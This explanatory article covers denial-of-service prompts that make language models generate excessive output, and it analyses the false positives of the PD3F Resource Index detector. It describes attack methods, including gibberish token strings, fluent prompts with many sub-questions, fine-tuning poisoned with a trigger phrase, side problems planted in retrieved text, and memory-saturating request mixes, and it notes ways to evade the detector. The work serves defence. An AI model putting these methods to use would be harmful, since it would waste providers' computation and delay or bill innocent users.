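# Detecting prompts built to exhaust a language model's computation, and the problem of false positives

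## How a prompt can exhaust a language model's computation

A resource-exhausting prompt is an input designed to make a language model use far more computation than an ordinary request. Typically the model responds at enormous length, which slows the service for other people or increases somebody's bill. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four names for such inputs: sponge attack, energy-latency attack, slowdown attack and resource-consumption denial of service. An operator who wants to stop them has to identify them among requests that come mostly from people with real questions, some of whom need very long answers, without flagging too many of those people.

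### How a service answers a request

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A server handles each request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and every new token becomes part of the input for the next. Decoding ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches a length limit.

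A short prompt can use a lot of computation in the decode phase, when the model generates its answer. Each output token needs its own pass through the model, and each pass loads all the model's weights from memory, as *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) explains. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes about 10,000 passes, while the prompt may have needed only one. Servers spread this work by batching, which means running many requests through the same pass, but a request that keeps generating tokens holds its place in the batch until it stops.

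To choose each token, the model also refers back to all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, the server stores two sets of intermediate results for each token, the keys and values, in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. This store is called the KV cache. If the prompt has S tokens, producing output token number t means reading about S + t cache entries, so an output of T tokens requires roughly TS + T²/2 reads in total. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how servers manage the cache, gives the same growth law for standard attention. With a 200-token prompt, going from a 300-token answer to a 10,000-token answer makes the output 33 times longer and the total cache reading nearly 500 times larger. Running time grows much more slowly than cache reading, because loading the weights takes the same time at every step, and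 Gu and colleagues treat the computation for generation as roughly linear in the number of output tokens. In both cases, an attacker wants to make the output longer.

Nobody knows how long the output will be when the request arrives. The server has to allocate cache memory as the output grows. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) makes this point about scheduling in general, but it matters just as much for detecting attacks, because a request that will use little computation can look the same when it is admitted as one that will use far too much.

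The length of the visible answer may not show how much computation a prompt used, because reasoning models generate working before they answer, and the user may never see it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, these reasoning tokens are hidden from API users but still take up space in the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), and OpenAI bills for them. A post on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Detection based on output length therefore has to count the hidden tokens too.

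Prices reflect the imbalance between input and output. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5. At those rates, the 200-token prompt costs about a third of a cent with a 300-token answer. With a 10,000-token answer, it costs about ten cents, roughly thirty times as much.

### Why one long request delays others

The KV cache stays in GPU memory until its request finishes, so a long output takes more memory and holds it for longer. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the cache size per token for common model designs as 2 × L × H × d × b bytes, where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units inside each layer), d the dimension of each head and b the bytes per number. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized, openly available model, needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 ×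 2 bytes, or 256 KiB, per token. A context of 10,000 tokens, including both prompt and output, therefore takes 2.44 GiB. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B needs 4.81 GiB for the same length, while DeepSeek-R1, which compresses its cache, needs 0.65 GiB.

This memory limits how many requests a machine can serve at once. When it fills up, the server preempts a running request by removing that request's cache from the GPU. It either copies the cache to ordinary memory or discards it and rebuilds it later, and the user waits in both cases. Meanwhile, the other requests keep growing and use up the freed space, so the same request can resume, produce a few tokens and be preempted again. In a test by Shi and colleagues with deliberately reduced memory, one request paused for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens, and then paused for another 26.3 seconds.

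They also replayed 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with a median output of 17,089 tokens, through three existing serving set-ups. In each, 21 to 23 percent of requests stalled for more than a minute, and about one in six stalled for more than five minutes. These were all legitimate questions with long answers, so a detector that treats memory pressure as a sign of hostility could flag innocent users. The workload was unusually heavy. A few hostile prompts among mostly short requests would do less harm, though a steady supply of them could push a server towards the same state. Admitting fewer requests at a time prevents the stalls but makes people queue. In the same replays, a simple cap on simultaneous requests delayed the first token by several minutes.

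A very long prompt also slows every other answer being generated in the same batch, because the requests share each pass through the model, and the slowest operation determines how long the pass takes. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to split the prompt into chunks and interleave them with the decoding of other requests.

### Floods, jailbreaks and expensive prompts

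The familiar way to knock out an online service is to flood it with requests, each of which may take little computation. Operators respond by limiting how many requests one sender can make, or how large each may be. A resource-exhausting prompt instead makes a single request cause a lot of work. Gu and colleagues stress that one well-formed input of ordinary size can be enough, so it often passes the filters that stop a flood. They compare it to an older attack on conventional software, in which a short input makes a pattern-matching routine run as slowly as it can. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, also distinguishes floods from single demanding requests. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists "repeated requests" and "resource-intensive queries" as separate scenarios, though an attacker can combine them. Unbounded consumption was tenth in OWASP's 2025 list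 of risks for language-model applications and is sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A resource-exhausting prompt need not ask for anything forbidden, so a filter that looks for dangerous content may miss it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the threat by the excessive and unnecessary generation it triggers, and contrasts that with drawing out harmful output or private information. Checking the quality of the answer may not help either, since some attacks leave the final answer correct and only increase the computation needed to reach it.

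The remaining difference is purpose. A benign request is one that somebody sends to get the answer, however long, with no aim of wasting computation. The server cannot observe that purpose, so every detection method has to infer it from one or more of the prompt's text, the output as it appears, and the request's resource signature, which is its pattern of running time, memory, processor use, input length and output length. A request for a full software module or a long proof can look much the same as an attack by these measures, which leads to false positives.

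### Who sends such prompts, and who pays

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao et al., 2026) describes three typical kinds of attacker. A malicious user or a business competitor can send the prompt directly to run up a provider's costs or slow its service. A third party can plant text in a document or code repository for someone else's model to process. An untrustworthy intermediary between a customer and the model can alter the customer's request on the way. In the last two cases, the request comes from the account of someone who has done nothing wrong.

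Who pays for the extra computation depends on how access is priced. The provider pays if access is free or covered by a flat subscription. If customers pay by the token, an attacker using a personal account pays for the output, and other users are harmed only by delays. When the attack comes from planted text, the innocent customer pays. A company that offers the public a chatbot built on a rented model is vulnerable because it pays for the tokens its visitors generate. OWASP uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-per-use pricing to cause unsustainable costs.

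How much harm follows from a given prompt is hard to read off from the prompt alone. Gu and colleagues argue that the same increase in a model's work can be harmless on one system and catastrophic on another, depending on spare capacity, existing limits and how many users share the hardware. Most published attacks report only the increase. Overload can also happen with no attacker at all: Zhang and colleagues point to the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of what its reasoning would cost together saturated the available capacity. (Their source is a post on the website of a cryptocurrency exchange, so the details deserve some caution.)

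### Sponge Examples

In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning component of a system. They had noticed that inputs of the same size could take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process, and they searched for the ones that took the most. The worst inputs raised both about thirtyfold on translation models, but raised energy use by only 1 to 3 percent on image classifiers. Against Microsoft's commercial Azure translator, inputs of 50 characters increased the response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The team sent these inputs one at a time and concluded that rate limits are not a sufficient defense.

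They proposed measuring, before deployment, how much computation natural inputs use, then setting a threshold and returning an error for any request that exceeds it. This limits the damage from any one request. It suits translation fairly well, because a legitimate translation is about as long as its original. But a general chatbot may need ten words or ten thousand to answer a ten-word question, so a threshold on computation alone would cut off legitimate long answers along with attacks. Judging whether a more sophisticated rule does better requires counting both the attacks it misses and the legitimate requests it blocks.

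### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector either flags a request or lets it through, and the request is either an attack or benign, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a hypothetical detector that has examined 100 attacks and 100 benign requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
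| Benign requests | 30 false positives (FP) | 70 true negatives (TN) | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

"Positive" here only means that the detector raised a flag. Research papers summarise such a table with some or all of these measures:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 90 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks: TP / (TP + FP) = 90/120 = 75 percent.
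- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that the detector flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 30/100 = 30 percent.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged requests that are benign: FP / (FP + TP) = 30/120 = 25 percent. It always equals 1 minus precision.

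The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both have the 30 wrongly flagged requests as their numerator. The false-positive rate is the chance that the service will flag an honest request, which is 30 percent here and matters to ordinary users. Employees who review flagged requests need the false discovery rate, the share of those requests that are false alarms, which is 25 percent.

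Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so adding more benign requests of the same sort doesn't change them. Precision, F1 and the false discovery rate use both rows, so they change with the proportion of attacks in the test, and precision can fall sharply when attacks are rare. F1 also leaves out the 70 true negatives. The invented detector flags three in ten benign requests but still has a respectable-looking F1 of 0.82.

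## The kinds of attack and the resource use each one shows

The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts attacks that produce very long outputs into two regimes, by whether the output is still on the task and whether the model could still end it normally. In overthinking, both are true, but the output is much longer than the task needs, usually because the model over-explains or keeps rechecking its work. In unbounded drift, the output has left the task or the model has lost its normal stopping behaviour, often because it is stuck in a loop.

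Length alone does not distinguish overthinking from drift. An output can also begin as overthinking and turn into drift, and the survey then classifies it by whatever mainly keeps it going. Loops tend to last because each repetition makes the next more likely, but a program can often spot them by counting repeated text. Overthinking is harder to recognise because it may look like an extreme version of a careful answer.

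### Meaningless strings that delay the end

A non-semantic attack is a resource-exhausting prompt made wholly or partly of meaningless token strings. The strings make the end-of-sequence token less likely or push the model into repeating itself. In 2021 and 2022, attacks on translation systems had a similar effect with tiny changes to the input sentence. GCG-DoS (Geiping and colleagues) and Engorgio applied the idea to large language models in 2024. The examples in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) are runs of unrelated words, word fragments and characters from several scripts, which are easy to tell from a real question.

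The original results are now dated, but Miao and colleagues reran both attacks in 2026 as comparisons for their own Chatter Attack, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Engorgio more than tripled the average output length of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, but increased that of R1-7b, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, by only about a third. GCG-DoS raised R1-7b's average from 424 tokens to 1,159, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 639. These figures may understate the older attacks, because researchers promoting a rival attack have little reason to optimize the ones they compare it with.

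A non-semantic prompt can also consist of ordinary words. The EOGen attack in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts of three to seven English-like words that mean nothing together. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs averaged 1.39 times the model's context window, compared with 0.51 for random strings of three to seven words and 0.27 for ordinary instructions. On the other two models, EOGen did about as well as random words, with 0.47 against 0.42 on Llama-2-7B and 0.49 against 0.50 on DeepSeek-Coder. Both are base models, which continue text and haven't been trained as assistants, so they may produce long outputs whatever the input.

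The team's other attack, RL-GOAL, adds up to 64 machine-chosen tokens to a prompt and has a much larger effect. On Phi-3-mini, 46 percent of outputs reached the 16,384-token limit, compared with 2.3 percent without the added text. The average response took 220 seconds instead of 49. The tests covered only small models, most with short context windows, and Manu and colleagues say they do not know how far the findings extend to larger models.

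### Fluent requests with many subtasks

A fluent attack is a resource-exhausting prompt written in normal, meaningful language. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the AutoDoS attack, which expands an ordinary-sounding question into many sub-questions that each call for a detailed answer. The model responds with organised, relevant text until it reaches the limit. The later survey, which has the same lead author, classifies this as overthinking. Some of the prompts also state a modest word count that the output exceeds, so a detector cannot rely on the length a prompt states.

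These results are also dated, since they come from 2024 models. Several open models wrote 8,192 tokens, the test's limit. On a simulated server, eight simultaneous attack requests caused a crash, while 64 ordinary requests used only 45 percent of the memory. In the worst case, the server completed requests at about 1/250 of its normal rate. The paper's abstract reports this as a more than 250-fold rise in latency, because its latency figures are the inverse of throughput. The total time for a user's request rose 18-fold, from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds.

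### Models that an attacker has poisoned

*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes P-DoS, an attack that changes the model as well as the prompt. The attacker tampers with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use, so that the model stops normally on most requests but keeps generating when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The server's output limit still applies.

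In one set-up, poisoned examples made up 1 percent of the training data. The largest effects came from a version that changes the training objective to suppress the end-of-sequence token, so the attacker must control the training, not just some of the data. This version made average outputs 106.8 times longer on one set of test questions and 141.5 times longer on another. These results are also from 2024.

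The prompt can be a normal question apart from the trigger, which may be a harmless phrase that the operator has no reason to look for. The attack may be easier to detect in the output, because the poisoned examples teach the model patterns such as repetition and counting. Gu and colleagues distinguish the part of a system whose resource use rises from the route an attacker takes to reach it. P-DoS takes a different route from the other attacks here, but it also increases the resources used by token-by-token generation. An operator measuring time and memory would see much the same pattern as with those attacks.

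### Attacks on reasoning models

An attack on a reasoning model can lengthen the reasoning that comes before the answer and leave the answer intact. OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, places a demanding side problem in text that the model reads along with the user's question, such as a retrieved document. When Miao and colleagues tried one version on the reasoning model QwQ-32b, the model's average output length on GSM8K more than doubled, while accuracy fell from 99.5 to 99.3 percent. Another version did not lengthen the output.

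In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found strings of only 20 tokens that produce very long outputs. They selected the strings by output length alone, so the strings need not mean anything. In June and July 2025 they tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with outputs capped at 4,096 tokens. ThinkTrap generally brought outputs closer to that cap than four earlier methods did, and it also worked on a Llama model with no separate reasoning stage. The long outputs repeated the same ideas in different words, so they were not simple loops.

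On a small server that allowed 32,768 output tokens, each ThinkTrap prompt caused about four minutes of computation. The attack sent ten prompts a minute, and after 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest GPU had risen from under 4 GB to 8 GB and requests were failing. The server ran a general-purpose software library on four consumer graphics cards, so a commercial service would probably be harder to overload.

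Chatter Attack places 20 tokens in front of an ordinary question. The model starts by expressing doubt and then keeps questioning its own working. The output looks like overthinking, since the model is still working on the problem. On R1-7b, the average time for a GSM8K problem rose from 4.7 to 105 seconds and accuracy fell from 99.4 to 70.4 percent, mainly because many outputs reached the limit before giving an answer. On the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 16.4 percent. Other models were less affected, with GSM8K outputs becoming 3.3 times longer on QwQ-32b and 7.8 times longer on gpt-oss-20b.

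### Chains of tool calls in agents

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reads the results before choosing the next one. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists tool-call chaining as a separate category, in which a single input leads an agent to make many further calls to tools or models. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes two related attacks. LeechHijack makes an agent do extra work for the attacker while the agent's visible output stays normal, and CORBA spreads self-copying prompts between agents that communicate with each other. The survey doesn't report the size of either attack's effect.

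Each call in such a chain may be of ordinary length, but the number of calls rises, and so does the total number of tokens, especially if the agent resends its whole history each time. An operator therefore has to add up the calls in a task to see the excess.

The table summarises the traces and gives one measured effect for each attack or group. "History" marks attacks from before 2025.

| Attack | Prompt | Output | What rises | Measured effect |
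|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-DoS, Engorgio (history, 2024) | Unreadable string | Repetition, or text that fails to end | Output tokens, time, cache memory | Engorgio: 253 to 850 tokens on gpt-oss-20b, rerun in 2026 |
| EOGen, RL-GOAL (2025) | Words or tokens with no joint meaning, alone or added to a prompt | Text that runs on, sometimes to the limit | Output tokens, time, cache memory | RL-GOAL: 2,687 to 11,061 tokens on Phi-3-mini, 2025 |
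| AutoDoS (history, 2024) | Fluent request with many sub-questions | Organised and relevant, up to the limit | Output tokens, time, cache memory | 16,384 tokens, the limit, on GPT-4o, 2024 |
| P-DoS (history, 2024) | Normal question plus a trigger phrase | Repetition, counting or similar, without a normal end | Output tokens, time, cache memory | 106.8 times longer on a poisoned open-source model, 2024 |
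| OverThink (2025) | Normal question, with a side problem in the accompanying text | Usually a correct answer after long working | Reasoning tokens, time, cache memory | 991 to 2,314 tokens on QwQ-32b, rerun in 2026 |
| ThinkTrap (2025) | String of 20 tokens | Redundant in meaning, varied in wording | Output tokens, time, cache memory | About 4,096 tokens, the limit, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
| Chatter Attack (2026) | Normal question after a 20-token prefix | Repeated self-doubt, sometimes with no final answer | Reasoning tokens, time, cache memory | 424 to 13,346 tokens on R1-7b, 2026 |
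| Tool-call chaining | Text that the agent reads during its work | Many calls, each possibly short | Number of calls, total tokens | No size in the survey |

### Where grouping by resource use fails

Apart from the last row, the entries under "What rises" are nearly identical. RL-GOAL, ThinkTrap and P-DoS can all turn a short input into an output that reaches the length limit, although their prompts look different. Once the server has cut an output off, its length can't distinguish between the survey's two regimes, because it doesn't show whether the model was about to finish or would have continued indefinitely. A legitimate long answer can also stop at the same point. Measurements of time, memory and length, such as those behind the Resource Index, can show that a request used a lot of resources, but working out why generally requires the text as well.

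The same attack can also affect resource use differently on different models. An AutoDoS prompt that Zhang and colleagues prepared against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 16,384 tokens on GPT-4o but ten on GPT-4o-mini. Ten tokens is shorter than most ordinary answers, so a detector based on resource use would not flag it, and there would be no harm to prevent. RL-GOAL often drove Phi-3-mini to its limit but never did so with Llama-2-13B-chat, though it still raised that model's average output from 369 to 2,055 tokens. GCG-DoS lengthened R1-7b's answers to GSM8K but not QwQ-32b's.

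Model family is a poor guide to which models share a weakness. Li and colleagues took ThinkTrap prompts prepared for one Llama-based model and tried them on four other models in the Llama family, whose outputs stayed below 800 tokens. The prompts transferred much better between models fine-tuned on the same output from DeepSeek-R1, even when the underlying models were different, so the team suspected that the weakness comes from fine-tuning. An operator who changes models or fine-tunes the current one may therefore have to measure attack signatures again.

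The same model can respond differently to an attack depending on its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. ThinkTrap tended to produce repetitive wording at low temperature and longer, more chaotic text at higher temperatures. A detector that counts repeated phrases might therefore catch the attack at low temperature but miss it at higher ones.

### Attacks on the serving software

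The attacks described so far all make the model do more work, but longer outputs do not necessarily delay other users. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as a running one finishes. Other requests therefore keep moving through the batch even when one does not end. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested this with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and a batch size of 16. Even when 50 to 75 percent of the requests came from an attack that induces loops, other users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token and about 7 percent longer for each later token.

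Miao and colleagues got a very different result on their own server, where a mix with only 10 percent Chatter Attack requests made the wait for the first token two to three times longer. Memory probably explains much of the difference, because the protection Wang and colleagues describe holds only while the KV cache has room. In the Chatter Attack test, cache use rose sharply and requests piled up.

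Wang and colleagues then designed an attack on that shared memory, called Fill and Squeeze. It combines requests that produce long outputs with requests that produce short ones to keep the cache at its limit, and the requests can be written in plain language. The server admits requests in order of arrival, so when the first in line needs more memory than is free, all the requests behind it wait, including those that would fit. The server also keeps preempting running requests.

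Plain-language prompts raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on Gemma3-12B. The Qwen3-8B attack took 180 requests and cost 75 cents at the assumed prices. These results apply to vLLM's default settings on a single GPU, with no per-customer memory quota or prompt filter. Spreading the model over eight GPUs made the attack ineffective.

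The clearest signs of Fill and Squeeze are a nearly full cache, a growing queue and frequent preemptions across the server. The length of any single request may not reveal the attack, since some of the attacker's requests are deliberately short. The victims' requests take far longer than usual even though their prompts and answers are of ordinary length, so a detector that scores each request by its running time could flag the victims and miss the attacker. The server-wide signs don't prove an attack either, because legitimate olympiad problems caused the same kind of stalls when Shi and colleagues replayed them.

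## The Resource Index: grouping requests by time, memory and length

*PD3F* (Pluggable and Dynamic DoS-Defense Framework; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the false positives of a simple threshold on computation by giving each request two scores. The consumption index measures how much of the system's resources the request used, and the tendency index measures how closely the proportions of those resources match those of an average benign request. Together the scores form the Resource Index, which the full system uses to decide how to treat a user's later requests. The paper's lead author also led the work on the AutoDoS attack.

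### Five measurements

Both scores come from five measurements, taken between the moment the model starts on the prompt and the moment it produces its last token:

- T is the running time.
- M is the highest GPU memory use during that time.
- G is the highest GPU utilisation, a percentage that shows how busy the processor is.
- L_in is the number of input tokens.
- L_out is the number of output tokens.

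These five measurements form a vector, (T, M, G, L_in, L_out). The index compares this vector with the average vector of past benign requests, so an operator needs a history of requests already known to be benign.

The table gives invented values for an average benign request, an attack, and an honest user's short request for a long report.

| Request (invented values) | T (seconds) | M (GB) | G (percent) | L_in (tokens) | L_out (tokens) |
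|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign average | 7 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 250 |
| Attack | 115 | 20 | 95 | 85 | 4,096 |
| Benign long report | 84 | 20 | 95 | 85 | 3,000 |

The attack runs until it reaches 4,096 tokens, the output limit Zhang and colleagues used in their tests. All three requests take about 0.028 seconds per output token, so the attack takes more time than the report only because its output is longer.

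Memory is the same in every row, which is roughly realistic for a small model. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The attack's 4,181 tokens of input and output would add only about half a gigabyte of cache on Llama-3.1-8B, according to the formula from Shi and colleagues. GPU utilisation doesn't vary much either, because ordinary requests already bring it close to 100 percent.

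These measurements are also harder to take on a busy server. Zhang and colleagues ran one request at a time, so all memory and processor use belonged to that request. On a server that batches requests, the GPU's readings cover the whole batch, and an operator would need a way to divide them among the requests. Running time also depends on the other requests, which is why victims of Fill and Squeeze can have a high T.

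### The consumption index

The consumption index, I_c, uses T, G and L_out, which Zhang and colleagues consider most closely related to the load on the server. It divides the length of the request's vector by the length of the average benign vector, where "length" has its geometric sense, as in Pythagoras' theorem:

I_c = √(T² + G² + L_out²) ÷ √(T² + G² + L_out²) for the benign average

An average benign request therefore scores 1. With the invented values, the benign average has length √(7² + 90² + 250²), or about 265.8. The other two requests work out as follows:

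- Attack: √(115² + 95² + 4,096²) ≈ 4,098.7, and 4,098.7 ÷ 265.8 ≈ 15.4.
- Long report: √(84² + 95² + 3,000²) ≈ 3,002.7, and 3,002.7 ÷ 265.8 ≈ 11.3.

Output length supplies 99.9 percent of the sum under the square root for the attack and 99.8 percent for the report. Without running time, the scores would still be 15.4 and 11.3. Output length accounts for so much because the formula adds squares of quantities in different units, and a long output has thousands of tokens but takes only a hundred or so seconds. Zhang and colleagues do not describe converting the measurements to a common scale.

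Rescaling would give running time more influence but would do little to separate these two requests. Dividing each measurement by its average over benign requests before applying the formula gives 13.4 for the attack and 9.8 for the report. The attack still scores about 1.4 times as high, because running time rises in step with output length and so adds little new information.

### The tendency index

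Zhang and colleagues added the tendency index, I_t, to provide a different kind of evidence. They calculate it in two steps from time (T), memory (M), input length (L_in) and output length (L_out).

First, subtract the mean of the four numbers from each of them, for both the current request and the benign average. Then take the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors, x and y:

I_t = (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

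Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. After the subtraction, it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of four numbers. It does not depend on overall size, so multiplying all four measurements by ten would leave the score unchanged.

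(The printed formula contains a slip. It subtracts the centred vector from the original, which leaves the mean in all four positions and would give every request a score of 1. The surrounding text describes the calculation above.)

The four numbers for the benign average are 7, 20, 100 and 250, with a mean of 94.25. Subtracting the mean gives (−87.25, −74.25, 5.75, 155.75), which has length 193.4. The same steps for the other two requests give:

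- Attack: the mean is 1,079 and the centred vector is (−964, −1,059, −994, 3,017), with length 3,484.4. The sum of products is 626,922, so I_t = 626,922 ÷ (193.4 × 3,484.4) ≈ 0.93.
- Long report: the mean is 797.25 and the centred vector is (−713.25, −777.25, −712.25, 2,202.75), with length 2,544.1. The sum of products is 458,925, so I_t = 458,925 ÷ (193.4 × 2,544.1) ≈ 0.93.

The scores are 0.930 and 0.933. Despite the index's name, a high score means that a request resembles the benign average, and by this measure the attack resembles it closely. Output length is by far the largest of the four numbers in all three requests, and this mostly determines the cosine. The attack's output is 48 times as long as its input, compared with 2.5 times for the benign average, but this lowers the score only from 1 to 0.93. Even if the output grew without limit at the same speed, the score would not fall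 below 0.92.

This index also depends on the choice of units. Recording memory in megabytes instead of gigabytes would turn 20 into 20,000 and make memory the largest of the four numbers. The attack would then score 0.98 and the report 0.99, although the requests were the same. Dividing every measurement by its benign average was harmless for the consumption index but would make this one undefined. The benign average would become (1, 1, 1, 1), and subtracting its mean would leave only zeros, for which the cosine has no value. An operator would have to rescale another way, such as dividing by fixed maximum values.

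### Setting the thresholds

To decide which scores are normal, Zhang and colleagues use the interquartile range, a standard statistical method for finding outliers. For each index, take the scores of past benign requests and find the first quartile, Q1, which a quarter of them fall below, and the third quartile, Q3, which three quarters fall below. The thresholds are:

- Upper threshold = Q3 + λ × (Q3 − Q1)
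- Lower threshold = Q1 − λ × (Q3 − Q1)

The multiplier λ sets how far a score can fall outside the middle half of benign scores before it counts as abnormal. A larger λ reduces false positives but leaves more attacks undetected. The paper gives no value for λ, though 1.5 is the usual choice in statistics.

Suppose benign consumption scores have quartiles of 0.6 and 1.4, again invented values. With λ = 1.5, the upper threshold is 1.4 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.6. An output of about 680 tokens would exceed it, and both the long report and the attack are far above it. To let the report through and still catch the attack, λ would have to be between about 12.4 and 17.5. At λ = 15, the threshold would be 13.4, and an attacker could generate about 3,500 tokens per request without crossing it. Because output length dominates the score, choosing λ is nearly the same as choosing a maximum output length.

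The index has one advantage over a fixed limit because it adapts to what a service's users normally do. On a service whose average answer takes 42 seconds and runs to 1,500 tokens, the same long report would score only 2.0 and the attack 2.7, so both would look much less unusual.

The benign history also has to be free of attacks. A few extreme values barely change the quartiles, but they can substantially change the average vector in the denominator of the consumption index. If attacks like the one in the table made up a tenth of the history, the average output would rise from 250 to about 635 tokens and the attack's consumption score would fall from 15.4 to 6.4.

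### Two benign clusters and six regions

Zhang and colleagues plotted requests to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by their two scores and identified two stable clusters of benign requests. They write that they "applied clustering accordingly", but they name no clustering algorithm. In practice, they draw thresholds on the plot and sort requests by region.

An appendix divides the plot into six regions, using one boundary for consumption and two for tendency. The descriptions and lengths in this table come from the paper, but the tendency scores in the last column are based on the invented benign average, with 20 GB of memory and 0.028 seconds per output token.

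| Region | Consumption | Tendency | What the appendix expects there | Example: input and output tokens | Tendency with invented average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Long input, normal output | 5,330 and 506 | 0.12 |
| B | Low | Middle | Ordinary requests | 277 and 201 | 0.69 |
| C | Low | High | Short outputs, very similar to the benign average | 73 and 209 | 1.00 |
| D | High | Low | Possibly long inputs with slightly longer outputs | None in the tests | |
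| E | High | Middle | Attacks | 85 and 4,096 | 0.93 |
| F | High | High | Possibly benign requests for long text | None in the tests | |

The invented average puts the four examples in an order that fits the regions, with the attack's tendency between those of B and C. The formula without rescaling is therefore compatible with the paper's plot if the upper tendency boundary is above 0.93.

The example for region B is a multiple-choice law question, and the one for C is a grade-school arithmetic problem. The example for region A is a fluent request to design a financial services system, with a long series of sub-questions, and it looks very much like an AutoDoS prompt. None of the five benign test sets, which cover school mathematics, everyday reasoning, exam questions, programming and graduate-level science, contains questions of that kind. The model mostly repeated the prompt and stopped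 after 506 tokens, so if this was an attack, it failed. The Resource Index measures only the resources a request uses, and this one used little.

The main text and the appendix describe the attack region differently. The main text defines an attack as a request for which both indices exceed their thresholds, which seems to mean region F. The appendix places attacks in region E, where the tendency score lies between its two boundaries, and suggests that region F may contain benign requests for long text. An operator who took the main text literally could give the heaviest penalty to people with long documents and a mild one to attackers.

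One interpretation would reconcile the two. If one benign cluster has low tendency scores and the other has high ones, the gap between them could count as abnormal, and a request in region E would then be abnormal on both indices. This fits the names of the two boundaries, which refer to tendency values below and above 0.5. It would also explain why the main text uses the heading "Normal Request Rotation" for requests with only one index in the normal range, since those would include the ordinary requests in region B. But Zhang and colleagues do not spell this out, so anyone rebuilding the detector from the paper would have to guess.

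### Where a long report lands

Under the appendix's rules, the invented long report falls in region E with the attack. Its consumption score is above any ordinary threshold, and its tendency score is almost identical to the attack's. A tendency boundary could separate them only if it fell between 0.930 and 0.933.

Some long benign outputs would fall in a different region. Suppose a user pastes in a draft of 1,200 tokens and asks the model to expand it to 3,000. If time, memory and GPU use are the same as for the report, the consumption score is again 11.3, but the tendency score rises to 1.00 because the ratio of output to input is now close to the benign average. This request would fall in region F, where benign long text should be, according to the appendix. It is separated from the report by the length of its prompt, which has little to do with whether either user is honest. An attacker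 could exploit this by padding a short attack prompt with ordinary text.

Regions D and F stayed empty in the tests, probably because the benign requests in the five test sets mostly call for short answers, which left few or no long benign outputs to plot. The clean separation between benign requests and attacks on the plot is therefore little evidence of where a benign one-sentence request for a full report would fall.

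### The score arrives after the cost

Of the five measurements, only the length of the prompt is known when a request arrives. The other four (T, M, G and L_out) are not final until generation ends.

Zhang and colleagues report that calculating the index takes less than a hundredth of a second, while generation takes 7 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 158 seconds for the one with 70 billion. But by the time the invented attack has a consumption score of 15.4, the server has already spent 115 seconds on it and produced all 4,096 tokens. The score can therefore only affect how the service treats the same user afterwards, which PD3F does through a reputation score for each account.

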